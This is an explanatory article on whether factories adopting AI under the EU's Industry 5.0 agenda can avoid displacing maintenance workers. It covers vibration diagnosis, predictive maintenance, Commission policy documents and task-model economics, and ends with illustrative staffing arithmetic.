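# Industry 5.0 and factory jobs: can AI be used without displacing maintenance workers?

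## What are Industry 5.0 and industrial maintenance?

Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's name for an industry that is human-centric, sustainable and resilient as well as productive. Industrial maintenance keeps factory machines running through cleaning, inspection, finding out why machines fail, and repair. Software that monitors machines for faults does part of that work, so a factory that adopts artificial intelligence must soon decide what its maintenance workers will do.

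Industry 5.0 takes its number from Industry 4.0, a term coined in Germany. In December 2010, Henning Kagermann of the engineering academy acatech, Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the research ministry were looking for a name for a government research project on "cyber-physical production systems". These are factories in which machines, workpieces and software constantly exchange data. In an interview, DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021), Wahlster recalls that they found the technical term unwieldy and chose "Industrie 4.0", partly to suggest a fourth industrial revolution and partly because software versions are numbered that way. They published the idea on 1 April 2011, and Chancellor Angela Merkel used the name two days later at the opening of the Hanover trade fair. Industry 4.0 has since come to mean connecting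 machines, sensors and software so that a company can use data to monitor and control production. Its inventors did not expect it to remove workers from factories. Kagermann and Wahlster (2022), in *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, wrote that physical and software assistants would support employees in complex tasks, and that trade unions had taken part throughout.

A few academics were already writing about an "Industry 5.0" when the European Commission's research directorate held two workshops on the idea in July 2020. The policy brief that followed, *Industry 5.0* (2021) by Maija Breque, Lars De Nul and Athanasios Petridis, argues that over its ten years Industry 4.0 had concentrated on digital efficiency and neglected its original principles of social fairness and sustainability. It describes Industry 5.0 as complementing and extending the older programme, with three aims. Human-centric production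 starts from the needs, skills and rights of workers and adapts the technology to them. Sustainable production re-uses materials and cuts energy use and waste. Resilient production can withstand a shock such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page still lists the same three aims in 2026 and calls Industry 5.0 a "forward-looking vision".

### Who maintains the machines

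Three occupations do most of this work in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Outlook Handbook entry *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*.

Industrial machinery mechanics, by far the largest group, find and fix machine faults, ideally before the faults damage the machines or their products. They work on robotic welding arms, assembly-line conveyors and hydraulic lifts. They read technical manuals, run diagnostic tests, take equipment apart, and repair or replace components. Many also weld and use lathes and grinders. They may receive more than a year of training on the job.

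Machinery maintenance workers clean and lubricate machines, check how well they are running, and follow a maintenance schedule. They test damaged parts to see whether a machine needs a major repair, which they generally leave to a mechanic. Their training typically lasts a few months to a year.

Millwrights install, dismantle and move machines, for instance when a plant clears floor space for new equipment. Assembling one machine can take them several weeks. Most learn the trade through a three- or four-year apprenticeship, with up to 2,000 hours of paid work and at least 144 hours of technical instruction each year. Millwrights also replace worn parts, so the boundaries between the three jobs are loose. "Technician" is a broader term for skilled workers who look after technical equipment, including mechanics.

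### One fault, from vibration to record

If an electric motor that drives a pump starts to shake, an operator standing beside it may notice first. The operator can feel through the casing that the motor is running, but according to the US Department of Energy's *Predictive Maintenance Technologies*, an older guide for plant staff, human touch is too coarse to tell one part's vibration from another's. A sensor does better by converting the motion into an electrical signal and measuring it as displacement (how far the part travels), velocity (how fast it moves) or acceleration (how quickly that speed changes).

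Then somebody has to find the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this case to illustrate a mechanic's work, noting that the vibration may come from worn belts, weak motor bearings or something else. (A bearing is the part, often a ring of steel balls, that lets a shaft turn smoothly in its housing.) The usual technique is vibration signature analysis. Every moving part shakes at its own rate, and the sensor picks up all these motions added together. Software separates the sum into its frequencies and plots the strength of each. On a shaft that turns 30 times a second, an unbalanced rotor pushes on the housing once per turn and appears as a peak at 30 cycles per second. A pit in the bearing's outer ring causes a knock whenever a ball rolls over it, which happens several times per turn, so its peak appears at a higher frequency. Somebody who knows the machine's design can then identify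 the part. The Department of Energy stresses that this takes highly trained people, and that some faults take many hours of experience to diagnose properly.

Identifying the part that failed may still not explain the failure. In one of the Department's cases, a plant's pump bearings failed repeatedly. An infrared inspection confirmed that the lower thrust bearing was running warmer than the other bearing, but not why. Further investigation showed that the motor and pump were designed to be mounted horizontally, but the plant had hung the pump vertically below the motor to save floor space. This overloaded the lower bearing, and a new one in the same position would have failed too. The repairs cost $15,000, and the plant estimated its lost production at $30,000 a minute.

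The plant must then decide whether to stop the machine. No particular level of vibration marks the point of failure, and the Department of Energy considers absolute limits impossible to establish, so plants set their own thresholds for action from published severity charts and their own records. Much of the decision also depends on cost. On one 200-horsepower motor and pump, vibration analysis revealed bearings of the wrong size at both ends. The repair cost less than $2,700, whereas replacement after a failure would have cost more than $10,000. Suppose that stopping such a pump today loses $1,000 more output than waiting for a weekend shutdown. Waiting risks the difference between the two bills, about $7,300, so stopping today is cheaper if the chance of failure before the weekend is above roughly 14 percent (1,000 divided by 7,300). The threshold is lower still if the plant counts the output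 it would lose in a breakdown. The probability of failure is hard to know, and plants have traditionally relied on the mechanic's judgement rather than a number.

The mechanic then does the repair by hand, isolating the pump, taking it apart, fitting the new bearing and reassembling the unit. O*NET, the US government's database of occupational tasks, also lists examining the parts for breakage or excessive wear, which can confirm or overturn the diagnosis. After reassembly, the mechanic runs the machine to test it, and may run a first batch of product if it is a production machine. Finally, the mechanic records the repairs and the parts used, and orders new parts, according to VAView's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*, a task list that draws on O*NET.

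### Reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance

In the story above, the plant acted when the pump shook, but a plant can also act earlier or later. *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts these options into three strategies.

Under reactive maintenance, the plant runs the pump until it breaks or no longer performs to specification. This costs nothing in advance but is often the most expensive policy in the long run, because one broken part can wreck the parts around it and injure people. Thomas and Weiss think it makes sense for light bulbs, which are cheap, easy to change and harmless when they fail. They think it suits very little factory equipment.

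Preventive maintenance means servicing a machine on a fixed schedule, whatever its condition. For example, a plant might replace a pump's bearing after a set number of running hours. The hours are easy to count and the work is easy to plan, but the plant will sometimes stop a healthy pump and throw away a good bearing.

With predictive maintenance, the plant uses sensor readings and a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate when the pump will fail, and schedules servicing accordingly. The plant makes fewer needless stops, but it has to buy sensors and software and train people to interpret the results. Thomas and Weiss use the term somewhat more broadly to include servicing based on the pump's present condition, without a forecast.

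Most plants mix reactive, preventive and predictive maintenance. NIST's *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance* summarises a survey in which manufacturers on average described 45.7 percent of their maintenance as reactive, 31.8 percent as preventive and 17.3 percent as predictive. NIST found some respondents through notices in the mass media, so the shares are a rough guide to American industry, and they are several years old. In 2022, Kagermann and Wahlster called predictive maintenance "already widespread", which is compatible with the survey if many factories monitor a few critical machines and repair the others only when they break.

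### Where AI enters the repair

In the noticing stage, AI takes the form of a sensor alert. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) describes software that cuts the stream of sensor readings into short overlapping windows, and a model that learns from past cases how the readings change as a machine wears out. If it is a regression model, it estimates remaining useful life, the time left before failure, such as about 30 days for a pump. If it is a classification model, it estimates the probability of failure within a set period, such as a 20 percent chance that the pump will fail in the next week. The decision to stop the pump requires this probability. Both models need sensor readings and "event data", a history of breakdowns and maintenance work. The notes mechanics write after repairs therefore become data for later predictions, and a plant with careless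 records will have poorer alerts.

Maintenance assistants are language-model programs that help with diagnosis by answering a technician's questions from manuals, repair records and machine data. Harbola (2025), in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)*, built a system that also recommends repairs. It first converts a bearing's characteristic vibration frequencies into text, then has a language model judge from a handful of examples whether the bearing is faulty. Harbola tested the system on datasets of bearing vibrations. These tests are good evidence about how well it reads the signal, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a case like the vertical pump, where the problem came from how the plant had installed the machine.

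After the diagnosis comes the work order, which is the instruction to carry out a job. Software can now draft one when an alert arrives. A person or a program must then decide when the job should start, which technician should do it and whether that technician has the right skills. *A Recommendation System-Based Framework for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Timetabling Rescheduling* (2026) treats these decisions as one scheduling problem for preventive maintenance and proposes a recommender system to help people solve it. Here AI takes on part of a planner's or supervisor's job, and for the mechanic the main change is who assigns the work.

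Inspection robots are used in the noticing stage. They carry cameras, microphones or heat sensors around a plant, on rounds that a worker would otherwise walk.

All four tools deal with information about the pump. None of them takes out the old bearing and presses in the new one.

### Displacement and its opposite

Economists call it displacement when a machine or program takes over tasks that people did, so that the same output needs less of their labour. Displacement is central to the account of automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The productivity effect, which *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets against displacement, is the rise in demand for the remaining labour when automation lowers costs and output grows. A technology substitutes for workers if it lowers demand for their labour, and complements them if it raises that demand.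 Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) argues that automation commonly does both, and that commentators tend to notice only the substitution.

Both can happen in the same factory. Suppose a factory fits vibration sensors to all its pumps, and the worker who used to check them with a handheld probe loses that task. Breakdowns become rarer, the product becomes cheaper, and the factory sells more of it and builds another production line, whose pumps a mechanic must repair. The sensors have then substituted for one worker and complemented another. If sales do not grow, the factory does not build the new line, and the sensors only take work away.

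The question of whether factories can use AI without displacing maintenance workers has two parts: whether a factory that brings in AI needs fewer people to keep its machines running, and which people it needs. A single headcount is not enough to answer both. A factory might employ as many people as before but have replaced those who inspected and lubricated the machines with mechanics. It might also keep every mechanic's post but fill it with someone who has less training and a maintenance assistant on a tablet.

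## What does Industry 5.0 ask of a company that uses AI in its factories?

Under Industry 5.0, a company should judge a new system by its effects on workers, the environment and the plant's ability to withstand a shock, as well as by its returns. The European Commission has promoted this idea through policy briefs, a research roadmap and a questionnaire, none of which is legally binding. Separate laws govern AI and workers' data.

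### What the Commission has published, and with what force

In the policy brief of January 2021, Breque, De Nul and Petridis ask companies to treat workers as an investment rather than a cost, and to involve them closely in the design and deployment of robots and AI. They want every worker to be able to get an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and to object if a machine undermines their dignity. Some of this sounds like law, such as the line that fundamental rights are to serve as "incontestable guidelines" for the new workplace. But according to a notice at the front, the views are the authors' own and may not be the Commission's. The brief came from the research directorate, which funds technology and does not regulate employers. The next steps in the brief are mostly publicity, research funding and a search for rules that hold back innovation.

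The expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation (ESIR), a group of outside advisers, then wrote *Industry 5.0, a transformative vision for Europe* in January 2022 and *Industry 5.0 and the future of work* in July 2023. According to the European Commission's Industry 5.0 page, the group meant the papers to support research and innovation policy. They are advice to officials, so they would affect a factory manager only through what those officials then fund or propose. The Commission says it has since built parts of Industry 5.0 into its AI policy, skills programme and industrial strategy.

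The European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024) addresses governments and industry and looks ahead to 2030. (ERA stands for European Research Area.) It recommends certified training, shared test facilities, standards, and company practices that give workers and other stakeholders a part in decisions. One group of actions aims to improve monitoring and planning, with data protection, through AI, big data and digital twins, which are computer models of machines updated with sensor readings. In the foreword, Commissioner Iliana Ivanova encourages everyone concerned to "draw inspiration" from the roadmap.

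The roadmap has no power to make anything mandatory, although *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) says it makes monitoring workers' physical and mental state a "mandatory operational capability". The paper also says that the roadmap counts such monitoring among the key enabling technologies, which is a safer description. The roadmap does not require a company to fit sensors to its staff.

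The closest thing to a checklist for a single company is the Industry 5.0 Learning and Assessment Tool. The Commission developed it with its Community of Practice, a network of companies, unions, universities and public authorities. The Commission launched the network in November 2023, and it now has more than 350 members. For each of the three aims, a company answers questions about its production inputs, processes and outputs. The tool then uses a drawing of a tree to show where the company is doing well.

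Braun and Angione (2024), in *Testing and validation of the prototype Industry 5.0 Learning and Assessment Tool*, report on 160 interviews in 20 member states. Two interviewers read out 119 questions over video calls, 52 on human-centricity, 28 on sustainability and 39 on resilience. Many interviewees said the questions helped them reflect, but many also found them overwhelming, and some could not tell whether to answer for themselves, their team or the whole company. Interviewees asked for an explanation of the question about whether the company preserves "the cognitive dimension of work and autonomy in cognitive tasks". That question may be the most important of the 119 for a mechanic if a model will soon make the diagnoses. Other interviewees wanted questions written for the shop floor or questions about health and safety. Some small firms said they were mainly trying to survive until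 the next month.

Answers were most often "yes" on resilience and most often "no" on sustainability. Small businesses scored better than large ones on human-centricity, which Braun and Angione attribute to flatter hierarchies. These scores are poor evidence of what companies do, because the interviewers recruited people individually and through their own connections, "yes" was always the desirable answer, and 45 percent of the interviewees spoke as managers. At the network's second plenary, in March 2026, the tool was still a prototype. Its use is voluntary for now, but its designers hope that investors and policymakers will look at the results, so a bad score could one day have consequences.

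### The aims applied to a system that predicts failures

Suppose the factory with the shaking pump buys a predictive-maintenance system. The Commission's documents do not discuss such purchases in detail, but their three aims apply to most of the choices involved.

The human-centric aim depends first on who makes the decisions. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) imagines two firms with the same AI. In one, the software's recommendations go to supervisors, who pass instructions down. In the other, workers see the reasons for a recommendation and may override it, and their corrections improve the system. Espinal Maya expects the second firm to be more productive and considers the allocation of decisions the most consequential part of the design, though only 14 of the 120 papers in the accompanying review had direct evidence on it. In the pump factory, the first arrangement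 sends a mechanic an order to change a bearing. The second sends the alert together with the rise in vibration behind it, so the mechanic can investigate and may find that the real trouble is how the plant mounted the pump. The 2021 brief's insistence on explanation and involvement clearly favours the second arrangement. The brief also calls for workers to be involved at every step, so the mechanics should have a say before the purchase, as the trade-union federation industriAll Europe also demands.

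Breque and colleagues want companies to develop training alongside the technology, let workers help design it, and give everyone a basic understanding of AI. They also want technology so intuitive that workers need no special skills to use it, and they welcome AI that guides workers through specialised tasks that would otherwise require expertise. They argue that this would be more inclusive, because more people could do the work, including people with reduced mental abilities. A mechanic may object that if software can guide a newcomer through a bearing diagnosis, the factory can fill the mechanic's post with someone on lower pay. The human-centric aim covers both the newcomer and the mechanic, and the brief doesn't explain how to choose between them.

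The factory must also decide what to record about its staff. The repair histories used to train a prediction model can easily include who did each job, how long it took and how often that person disagreed with the model. The brief lists privacy, autonomy and dignity as rights that technology must not infringe, but it does not specify which details a company may record. Predicting faults requires data on the fault and the part, but seldom on who did the repair. A factory could therefore leave out the worker's name, or keep it and bar managers from using it in appraisals.

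The AI system can make a factory more sustainable, since a machine repaired in time lasts longer and spoils less product, but it also uses energy. A pump with a 200-horsepower motor running at full load for 6,000 hours a year consumes roughly 900 megawatt-hours. If the system catches faults early enough to save 1 percent of that, the factory saves 9 megawatt-hours. A server drawing 500 watts around the clock uses 4.4 megawatt-hours a year, which is about half the saving from one pump but a trivial share of the saving from fifty. These figures are illustrative, but a factory can do the same calculation with its own, and should include any computing it rents elsewhere. Breque and colleagues make the same point about industry as a whole. They put network operators' share of world electricity at about 1 percent in 2015 and cite forecasts that data centres would need more in the 2020s.

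Resilience concerns how the factory copes when the AI system fails. A network outage is obvious because the screens go blank, and the mechanics can return to their rounds and the fixed schedule if the plant still has handheld probes and people who can use them. A failing model is harder to notice. If the factory starts pumping a thicker liquid, a model trained on the old one may miss a fault, and the screen will look the same as it does for a healthy pump. Breque and colleagues warn that dependence on digital technology exposes industry to malfunctions and cyberattacks, and that efficiency often reduces resilience because the cheapest arrangement may have a single point of failure.

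If a company cuts its maintenance crew to the number needed while the AI model is working, that crew would be one such point. The company therefore has its own reason to keep mechanics who can diagnose a pump without software, and to let them practise. Breque and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about staffing. They propose modular production lines, remotely operated factories, real-time risk monitoring and better cybersecurity, though remote operation would make a factory depend even more on its network.

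### Where the aims conflict

Replacing parts early to avoid breakdowns makes a plant more resilient but creates more waste. If a plant changes a bearing after four years when it would have lasted five, it buys and scraps a quarter more bearings. Better predictions reduce this conflict but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how much risk of a breakdown to accept for one more year of use.

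Safety can conflict with employment. Breque and colleagues cite 3.3 million non-fatal and more than 3,500 fatal accidents at work in the EU in 2017, and observe that machines could take over dangerous tasks fairly easily in the three sectors with the most accidents. A robot that inspects a hot, noisy pump room protects the worker who used to walk through it, but it also takes away part of that worker's job. The brief mainly discusses the safety benefit.

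The conflict is sharpest when the sensors monitor the worker. Pereira and colleagues surveyed 39 papers on such systems. Wearable devices can measure heart rhythm, sweating and muscle activity, and cameras can track the angles of a worker's joints. Software then uses these data to estimate fatigue or the risk of injury. In one trial, such devices predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers in a real factory. In another project, engineers used recorded video to find the most straining tasks and gave them to collaborative robots, which cut ergonomic stress by 13 percent. These benefits matter to people who lift motors and work bent over machines.

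A manager can use the same readings to see who is slow, who is tired and perhaps who is getting old or ill. Most testing has taken place under controlled conditions, so a wrong reading is quite possible. In the trial with 43 workers, the models did markedly worse on demographic groups they had not been trained on. Pereira and colleagues conclude from the trial that AI should allow for demographic differences, which presumably means giving the system still more personal data. They also found no publicly documented system that links live readings to work schedules and lets the workers respond. They write that workers "almost never participate" in the adjustments that such systems make to their tasks.

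Braun and Angione present German Bionic's powered exoskeleton as an example of human-centric technology, but it could also be used to monitor workers. It supports the wearer's lower back when lifting up to 36 kilograms, and its software reports on posture, safety, task performance and device use. Braun and Angione note that the company stores the data in compliance with data protection rules, but that does not settle who in the factory reads the task-performance report. If only the wearer and a safety officer see individual data, and supervisors see totals for a whole shift, the factory can keep most of the protection with much less surveillance. Whether a factory sets it up that way depends on the employer, the law and the workers' bargaining power.

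### What the documents promise about jobs

The 2021 brief does not include a guarantee against job losses. Neither does the Commission's current web page, which uses the phrase "quality jobs", nor Ivanova's foreword to the roadmap, which focuses on engagement, safety, well-being and learning.

Breque and colleagues acknowledge early in the brief that automation may undermine industry's role as an employer. In their chapter on workers, they respond to the fear of job losses by saying that technology, applied correctly, can make workplaces safer and more inclusive, which addresses the quality of jobs rather than their number. Later they accept that some skills will become obsolete, that companies cannot upgrade the skills of every worker, and that some people will lack the basic digital skills for retraining. They expect that not all workers will find a place in the transformed industries,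 consider society responsible for protecting those who don't, and suggest that this may require changes to welfare and taxation.

The brief does state that industry should aim "not to leave anyone behind", and it gives a favourable account of Operator 4.0, a set of eight designs for extending what a worker can do instead of replacing the worker with robots. One of the eight is the "analytical operator", a worker equipped with big-data analysis, which fits a mechanic using a failure-prediction system quite well. But these are aspirations and examples, with no numerical targets or deadlines.

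Industry 4.0 came closer to having an employment target. According to Breque and colleagues, Germany originally linked it to keeping the number of production employees "largely stable". Their definition of Industry 5.0 refers instead to goals "beyond jobs and growth". A factory could therefore install its prediction system, consult the mechanics, retrain most of them, lay off two in ten with public support, and claim with some justification to have followed Industry 5.0.

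Research on Industry 5.0 has not filled the gap either. Oeij, Lenaerts and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Conceptual Framework for Workforce Skills for Industry 5.0* that earlier studies stress the need for skilled workers but do not explain how jobs will change.

### Is the concept too vague to be useful?

Espinal Maya calls human-centricity, as scholars and policymakers now use it, "operationally vacuous". Of the 120 papers in the review, 76 dealt with Industry 5.0. Of those 76, 54 proposed conceptual frameworks and only 8 developed measurement scales. None of the scales measured human-centricity for a whole firm and linked it to productivity. Two pump factories can therefore treat their mechanics in opposite ways and both call themselves human-centric, because there is no agreed test to show that either is wrong.

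In 2021, Breque and colleagues described Industry 5.0 as an "open and evolving concept", intended to start a debate. That was reasonable then, but it is less satisfying now that scholars are still proposing new definitions. *Towards Industry 5.0*, for example, offers one after reviewing 160 articles and seven institutional reports.

A better reply is to build the missing measure, and two recent attempts are far apart. Espinal Maya treats the boost that AI gives to workers' output as a product of two factors:

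φ(D, W) = φ₀(D) × g(W, H)

Here D is the amount of AI in the firm, W is the design of the workplace, and H is the stock of human skill that AI can amplify, such as judgement. W has five parts, including who holds decision authority and whether the system learns from its users. A workplace is human-centric, on this definition, if improving any of the five parts raises φ. Espinal Maya proves that human-centric design maximises profit only when amplifiable skill makes up more than a certain share of the workforce's cognitive skill. The definition is precise and comes with a 36-item questionnaire, which Espinal Maya has not yet tested in firms. Its weakness is that it measures only what is good for output. A rule that protected mechanics' privacy but slightly lowered productivity would not make a workplace more human-centric on this definition, and a firm below the skill threshold would have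 no financial reason to adopt human-centric design.

*A Shift Toward Industry 5.0* (2026), from the EU-funded PROSPECTS 5.0 project, comes closer to the Commission's meaning. Its main indicator for AI and other collaborative technology requires that the company has adopted the technology, that it has trained people to use it, and that workers find it usable and beneficial. A failure-prediction system that mechanics cannot understand would not meet this indicator, however many breakdowns it prevented. But none of the framework's ten human-centric indicators counts the jobs that a technology removes. The closest is staff turnover, which does not distinguish a dismissed mechanic from one who left for better pay. The Commission also published a pilot study of possible indicators in February 2025, with tests in the automotive and energy-intensive industries.

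Another criticism is that Industry 5.0 is Industry 4.0 under a new name. This has some merit, since according to the brief, Industry 4.0 started out with social aims too. But there is some evidence that it neglected them. Ghobakhloo, Amoozad Mahdiraji and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and identified ways in which the shortcomings of Industry 4.0 had harmed sustainability. Dhondt (2025), who coordinates the EU-funded Bridges 5.0 project, argues that Industry 4.0 often treated workers as peripheral and replaceable. Dhondt also makes a practical argument that fits maintenance well. Specialised workplaces have few workers and therefore little data, so a company that wants to automate has to start from what its workers know.

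Dhondt writes that human-centricity "presupposes that companies are willing to take care of their workers", and he thinks this assumption deserves scrutiny. Breque and colleagues concede that firms investing in Industry 5.0 could for a time be less competitive than rivals that do not. They believe the investment pays off in the long run, partly because young workers prefer responsible employers, but a long-run return may not persuade a plant manager with a quarterly budget.

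### How far companies have taken it up

Few companies seem to know the term well. For an article also called *Industry 5.0*, Palinhas, Longras and colleagues (2026) approached about 200 manufacturers in northern Portugal between August and October 2024 and received 32 replies. Of these, 28 percent were familiar with Industry 5.0 and 60 percent were receptive to its principles. True awareness may be lower, because firms that had never heard of the concept were probably less likely to answer. The article also reports that 94 percent had at least intermediate knowledge of Industry 5.0, which is hard to reconcile with the 28 percent. With 32 respondents, neither number deserves much weight. Wavestone's *Industry 5.0 Barometer 2025* (2025), a survey of 600 respondents in France and Germany, found that productivity and quality remained the main reasons for digitalising factories.

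PROSPECTS 5.0 looked more closely at fewer companies. It began in January 2024 with 30 partners and 14 cases, according to *PROGRESS TOWARDS INDUSTRY 5-0*, a report in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects. The researchers first reviewed 879 articles and then ran a Delphi study, in which experts judge a list of statements over several rounds until their views converge. *Driving Industry 5.0 Success* reports that 14 experts reduced 32 hypotheses to 24 in two rounds. The project used this and other groundwork to draw up 33 provisional indicators, which it then took to its companies.

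Between July and October 2024, *A Shift Toward Industry 5.0* reports, 77 people from 14 companies attended workshops of 60 to 90 minutes. Five of the companies were small, six medium-sized and three large, and their products ranged from safety footwear and jewellery to lifting systems. Each group discussed an indicator, agreed whether the company measured it, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results that would matter to a factory with a failure-prediction system:

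| Indicator | Companies measuring it (of 14) | Average importance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace accidents | 12 | 4.38 |
| Staff turnover | 10 | 4.07 |
| Training and development | 9 | 3.83 |
| Energy used per unit of output | 8 | 3.86 |
| Waste generated | 7 | 3.51 |
| Downtime and recovery time | 7 | 3.73 |
| Workers' freedom to reshape their jobs | 6 | 3.18 |
| Representation in decision-making roles | 5 | 3.18 |
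| Response time to cyber incidents | 5 | 3.36 |

The companies mostly measured what factories measured long before Industry 5.0, above all accidents. Fewer tracked whether workers had a say, and the companies also considered this less important, so better measuring tools alone would probably not change much. The figures show what companies measured, not how they behaved. A small firm may involve its mechanics in every purchase without keeping statistics on it, and a firm that counts accidents may still have many. The companies had agreed to join an Industry 5.0 project, so they were probably more interested than most. CORDIS describes the framework as "tested and validated", but the later article describes the same exercise as an exploratory refinement, not a formal validation. By mid-2025 the project had not yet analysed its full dataset.

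In the workshops' open discussion, several participants said that companies often introduce AI and other digital tools without assessing how they affect workers' autonomy and skills, or whether workers find them usable. They were speaking about their own firms, mostly from the management side. The largest groups of participants were project managers, chief executives and human resources managers, and the published list of roles includes no mechanics or machine operators.

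## When does automation replace a worker, and when does it raise demand for one?

Economists often use the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo helped to develop, to study how automation affects workers. In this model, a job is a set of tasks, and the firm decides whether a person or a machine will do each one. A mechanic's tasks might include checking pumps for vibration, diagnosing faults, changing bearings and writing up repairs.

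### How a firm chooses what to automate

A firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Hellsten, Pulito and Schroeder (2026), in *Automation and the Changing Composition of Skill Demand*, write this condition in a form that is easy to apply. The firm automates task i if

r / a(i) < Σₖ sₖ(i) vₖ

The left side is the cost of using a machine. The rental price of capital is r, and a(i) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the task suits automation, so a task that suits it badly is expensive to automate. The right side is the cost of using a person, which is the sum of what the firm pays for each skill the task requires. The term sₖ(i) is 1 if the task requires skill k and 0 otherwise, and vₖ is the price of that skill.

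Suppose r is $60 a year per pump. Checking a pump by hand for 15 minutes a month takes three hours a year, which costs $120 at $40 an hour. If a(i) for this task is 0.8, sensors cost $75 a year (60 divided by 0.8), so the plant buys them. Changing the pump's bearing once a year takes five hours and costs $200 in labour. If a(i) for this task is only 0.01, a robot would cost $6,000 a year, so the mechanic keeps the task.

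The plant would automate the bearing change once a(i) rose above 0.3, but the vibration check only above 0.5, because the bearing change costs more in labour. Tasks with higher labour costs are therefore worth automating even when the machine is less suited to them. Diagnosis requires scarcer skills than greasing, so plants have a stronger reason to look for diagnostic software.

The condition leaves out the cost of the machine's mistakes. Suppose an assistant diagnoses a fault for $20 and a mechanic for $100, and each wrong diagnosis costs the plant $2,000. If the assistant makes 10 more mistakes than the mechanic in every 100 diagnoses, those extra mistakes raise its average cost to $220 per diagnosis, and the plant keeps the mechanic. With 3 more mistakes per 100, the average is $80, and the plant has a reason to let the assistant decide alone. The break-even point is 4 more per 100, and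 it is far lower where downtime is expensive. In the Department of Energy's case of the vertical pump, the plant put its lost production at $30,000 a minute, so a mistake that stopped the line for ten minutes would cost $300,000. An assistant there would break even at about one extra mistake in 3,750 diagnoses.

This arithmetic bears on an argument that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. A tool that replaces an expert must be almost flawless, but one that advises an expert can be useful despite its errors, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. They therefore expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases. The argument is persuasive where mistakes are expensive, but less so as error rates fall or where mistakes cost little, such as greasing a conveyor a week too early.

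Hellsten and colleagues also assume that either a machine or a person does a whole task, and that wages stay the same however many firms automate. Neither assumption is quite true. In most plants, a model raises an alert and a mechanic confirms it. If every plant dropped its vibration rounds, the workers who did them might accept lower pay for other work.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

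Displacement and the productivity effect pull in opposite directions, and the creation of new tasks adds a third effect:

change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement + new tasks

In the pump example, automation displaces three hours of work a year per pump. The productivity effect depends on the $45 a year that the plant saves on each pump and can pass on to its customers. If the sensors cost $115 instead of $75, the plant would still buy them and the worker would lose the same three hours, but the plant would save only $5. Automation that is barely cheaper than people is therefore the worst kind for workers, because it displaces as much labour as a much better machine would but creates almost no growth to offset the loss.

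Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of the value that firms add, and may reduce demand for labour even while it raises productivity. New tasks in which people have the advantage raise both labour's share and demand for labour. They used industry data to infer the strength of each effect. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their 2019 article to slower productivity growth, fewer new tasks and faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing.

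New tasks have mattered a lot over longer periods. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new work pays a premium because few people yet have the expertise for it. But new work can also be unskilled. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

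In the pump factory, somebody has to place the sensors, judge doubtful alerts, correct the repair records that the model learns from, and notice when its forecasts become less accurate. These tasks help mechanics only if the factory assigns them to mechanics. It could instead hire a data analyst or pay the software supplier to do the work remotely.

Hellsten and colleagues add a way to calculate how the remaining job changes. Suppose a mechanic spends 40 percent of the week on vibration checks, 20 percent on diagnosis, 30 percent on repairs and 10 percent on reviewing data and keeping records. If sensors take over the checks and the other tasks expand in proportion to fill the week, repairs rise to 50 percent, diagnosis to 33 and data work to 17. But data work complements the sensors, meaning it becomes more important once they are installed. Hellsten and colleagues multiply the weight of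 such tasks by a factor e^θ, where θ varies between occupations. If that factor is 2, the mechanic keeps the post but spends 29 percent of the week on data work, 29 percent on diagnosis and 43 percent on repairs.

*Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of the task model, describes four kinds of technological change. Two are automation and new tasks, and the other two make labour or capital better at tasks that each already does. A maintenance assistant that finds the right manual page in seconds makes labour better, since the mechanic still makes the diagnosis, only faster. No task has moved to a machine, so there is no displacement in the strict sense. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless consider the effect on workers' earnings uncertain, because higher output can push down the price of what workers produce. A mechanic who works faster in a plant with a fixed amount of work faces the same problem.

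### How many mechanics a plant needs

The task model describes whole industries. For a single plant, plain arithmetic is more useful:

mechanics needed = machines × jobs per machine per year × hours per job × share done by people ÷ hours per mechanic per year

This is an accounting identity and not a theory, and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

A plant has 200 machines, each of which needs 30 maintenance jobs a year at 5 hours a job, for a total of 30,000 hours of work. People do all the work, so their share is 1. Each mechanic works 1,500 hours a year, so the plant needs 20 mechanics.

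The plant then buys a prediction system that cuts the jobs to 24 per machine and a maintenance assistant that cuts the average job to 4.5 hours. The work falls to 21,600 hours, which takes 14.4 mechanics. The plant would have needed 16 mechanics with the prediction system alone and 18 with the assistant alone.

To keep all 20 mechanics busy, the plant must run about 278 machines, or 39 percent more than before. If inspection robots also took over a tenth of the remaining hours, the plant would need 13 mechanics and would have to run 309 machines to employ all 20.

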